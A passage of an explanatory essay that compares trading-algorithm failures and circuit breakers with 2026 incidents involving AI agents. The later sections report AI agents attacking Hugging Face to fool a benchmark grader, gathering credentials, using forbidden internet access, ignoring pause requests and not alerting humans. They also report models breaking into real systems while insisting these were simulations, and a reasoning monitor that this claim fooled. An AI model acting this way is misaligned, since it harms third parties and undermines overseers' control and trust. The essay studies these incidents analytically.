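They built a simple model to explain why that would matter. N traders repeatedly choose whether to buy or sell, and each does best by being in the minority. Every trader has a few strategies, assigned at random, and uses whichever has worked best recently. A strategy gives an instruction for each possible pattern of the last m price moves. If m is 2, there are four patterns (up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down) and 16 possible strategies, of which a set of eight captures the main differences. A hundred traders with so few strategies to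 choose from will often pick the same one and all buy or sell together. If σ is the typical gap between the number of buyers and the number of sellers, then:

σ ≈ √N when traders act independently

σ ∝ N when they crowd into the same strategy

With 101 traders, the gap is about 10 if they choose independently and 101 if they all make the same choice. Johnson and Zhao expected trading programs to crowd in this way because code that has to run in milliseconds must be short, and rival firms hire people with similar training who go to the same conferences.

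The evidence that these jumps happen is stronger than the evidence about what causes them. Price records do not identify who traded. Johnson and Zhao called their model deliberately oversimplified and said its resemblance to the data was not proof. The jumps became much more frequent around the 2008 financial crisis, but the researchers could not tell whether one had contributed to the other. They also did not measure the damage the jumps did, which may be slight when a share falls 1% and recovers a moment later.

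The words "in principle" also heavily qualify their point about the stop button. In practice, someone has to realise that the button needs pressing, and the regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation of the Flash Crash.

On 1 August 2012, staff at Knight Capital, a US broker, had 45 minutes to stop a faulty trading program, but the firm still lost more than 460 million dollars. The SEC (2013) found that Knight had wrongly installed new code in the program, which sent its customers' orders to the market. The mistake set off a defective old function that could not recognise when an order had been filled and so kept sending more. The program sent over 4 million orders, or about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Before the market opened, another of Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the program and identified an error. Knight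 had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Knight's staff did not understand what was wrong, so reacting faster would not have helped them much. An automatic check that compared the orders leaving the program with the orders coming in could have caught the fault within moments. The SEC listed the lack of such a check among Knight's failings.

### Circuit breakers since 2010

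In June 2010 US exchanges began to pause trading in a single share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. In 2012 the SEC approved a stricter replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down, which sets a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes and prevents trades outside it. For most large companies the band is normally 5% either way, so a share that has averaged $40 can trade only between $38 and $42. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The exchanges also banned stub quotes, the placeholder offers that led to the one-cent trades of 6 May.

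These rules deal directly with the absurd prices of the Flash Crash. They do less about a firm like Knight, which can buy billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares without pushing each price out of its band.

Heavy selling set off by fears about the Chinese economy severely tested the bands on 24 August 2015. In the first 15 minutes of trading, the shares of more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies fell to at least 10% below their previous closing price, according to an SEC staff study reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The worst trouble was in exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that investors can buy and sell like shares. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because traders buy the fund when it is cheaper than its holdings and sell the underlying shares. That morning, safeguards meant to prevent a catastrophic sell-off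 had kept many shares on the New York Stock Exchange from opening on time, so traders could not be sure what the funds were worth, and buying them was riskier.

InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that rapid drops in fund prices then set off 1,278 trading halts, 1,058 of them in just 327 exchange-traded products. A halt in a fund also stopped bargain hunters from buying it. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reported that SEC staff found opening procedures and trading rules had made the situation worse. Perrow's warning about safety devices applies here too, although the rules were not the whole cause. A large fund that tracks Nasdaq-listed companies was also extremely volatile, even though all Nasdaq shares opened on schedule, and 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts.

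A different safeguard, the market-wide circuit breaker, pauses US stock trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close. In 2010 the threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones, which the Flash Crash did not quite reach. The new rule stopped trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. On 16 March the S&P 500 still ended the day 12% lower, but this does not show that the pause failed, because investors had real reasons to sell and a circuit breaker can only give them time to think. It works best against a fall like the one on 6 May 2010, when prices had moved far from what most traders thought shares were worth.

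### Programs that learn to collude

The fund's program in 2010 followed a fixed rule, but some newer trading programs work out their own strategies. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system* that firms using similar AI models might take similar positions and then sell together in a crisis, much like the crowding in Johnson and Zhao's model. The committee also raised the possibility that a trading model could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely, though it had not observed this.

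*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) gives experimental evidence of a milder problem. The researchers had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Each program began by trying prices at random. It kept a running estimate of how much long-term profit each price would bring, given the prices in the previous round, and increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. The programs had no instructions to cooperate and no way to communicate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they generally settled on prices well above the competitive level. They had also learned to punish undercutting. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other, the other cut its price in response, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

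Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found something similar in a simulated financial market, described in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Their programs learned to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, which raised profits for all of them. In some conditions the threat of retaliation sustained this restraint, while in others the programs had simply all learned to be too cautious.

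Real markets are messier than these simulations, and few traders face the same rivals under the same rules for hundreds of thousands of rounds. But the experiments show that a program can reach an ordinary goal in a harmful way that nobody intended. Circuit breakers don't protect against collusion, because it can happen without a jump in prices.

### The AI agents of 2026

Barrat feared that a machine would go further than collusion and break out of its confinement to get what it needed. In July 2026, AI agents, which pursue a task by taking many actions on their own, did a limited version of this. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and had meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet.

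Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Some of the test's tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the automatic grader worked so that they could fool it.

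The attack was unnecessary even for the agents' own goal. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they had read the research paper about the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they got them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the grader did not check this. Like the fund's program in 2010, the agents acted on a false assumption about the system around them.

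Interaction between the programs also mattered in both cases. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Many acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The trading programs of 2010 affected one another only through the market, while the agents of 2026 shared discoveries, divided up the work and asked each other for permission. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments.

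People were again slow to understand what was happening, this time by weeks. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access. The managers who dealt with an outage caused by the agents in early July did not know how significant those signs were. Their repairs happened to erase the message board, the tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day without realising its own agents were responsible. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents, and the company connected them to the attack the next day. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed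 or failed to act on several warnings, much as Knight's staff had with their 97 emails.

Barrat could cite the agents, unlike the trading programs, as a partial example of Omohundro's basic drives. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the attack's busiest hour and found that 66 showed a general interest in acquiring login details or shared computing infrastructure. This fits Omohundro's prediction about resources.

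The evidence on self-preservation is less favourable to Barrat. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own run or make them fail their task, because the results would help other agents. One with a very large budget left wrote "Sacrifice rational" before going ahead. This can fit Omohundro's theory, which treats survival as a means to a goal, because these agents often thought they could no longer complete their own task. Still, they behaved unlike Barrat's stock-picking machine, which would do almost anything to avoid being unplugged.

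The attack also counts somewhat against Hägele and colleagues' expectation that AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Hundreds of agents worked for days to fool the same grader. They were not especially well organised, and sometimes overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to pause. A few had scruples, and one vetoed another's proposal to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, calling it manipulative. But none alerted a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that even considered it.

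Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices to analyze about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on AI agents for much of the work. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove confidential details. The broad account is well supported, since OpenAI's own report is consistent with it, but the counts of agents' motives are rougher.

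Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four smaller incidents in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. Each model worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done. It blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, by which it meant that the models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. Claude Mythos 5, for instance, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. When researchers reran parts of this incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

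Anthropic was also slow to discover one of the incidents, which took place in January 2026. A search of about 141,000 transcripts in July missed it, and staff found it in August. A search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

None of these incidents was an intelligence explosion like the one in *The Busy Child*. Wijk and colleagues think the OpenAI agents achieved things together that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. But the agents did this by pooling information and effort, and none designed a more intelligent successor. The Claude models were only trying to solve the exercises they had been given.

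The incidents show that it is harder to build a circuit breaker for an AI agent than for a share price. OpenAI concluded that it needed safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves", which is close to the lesson Bostrom drew from the Flash Crash. When Anthropic tested several automatic monitors on records of its incidents, those designed to block dangerous actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Another kind, which checks a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.
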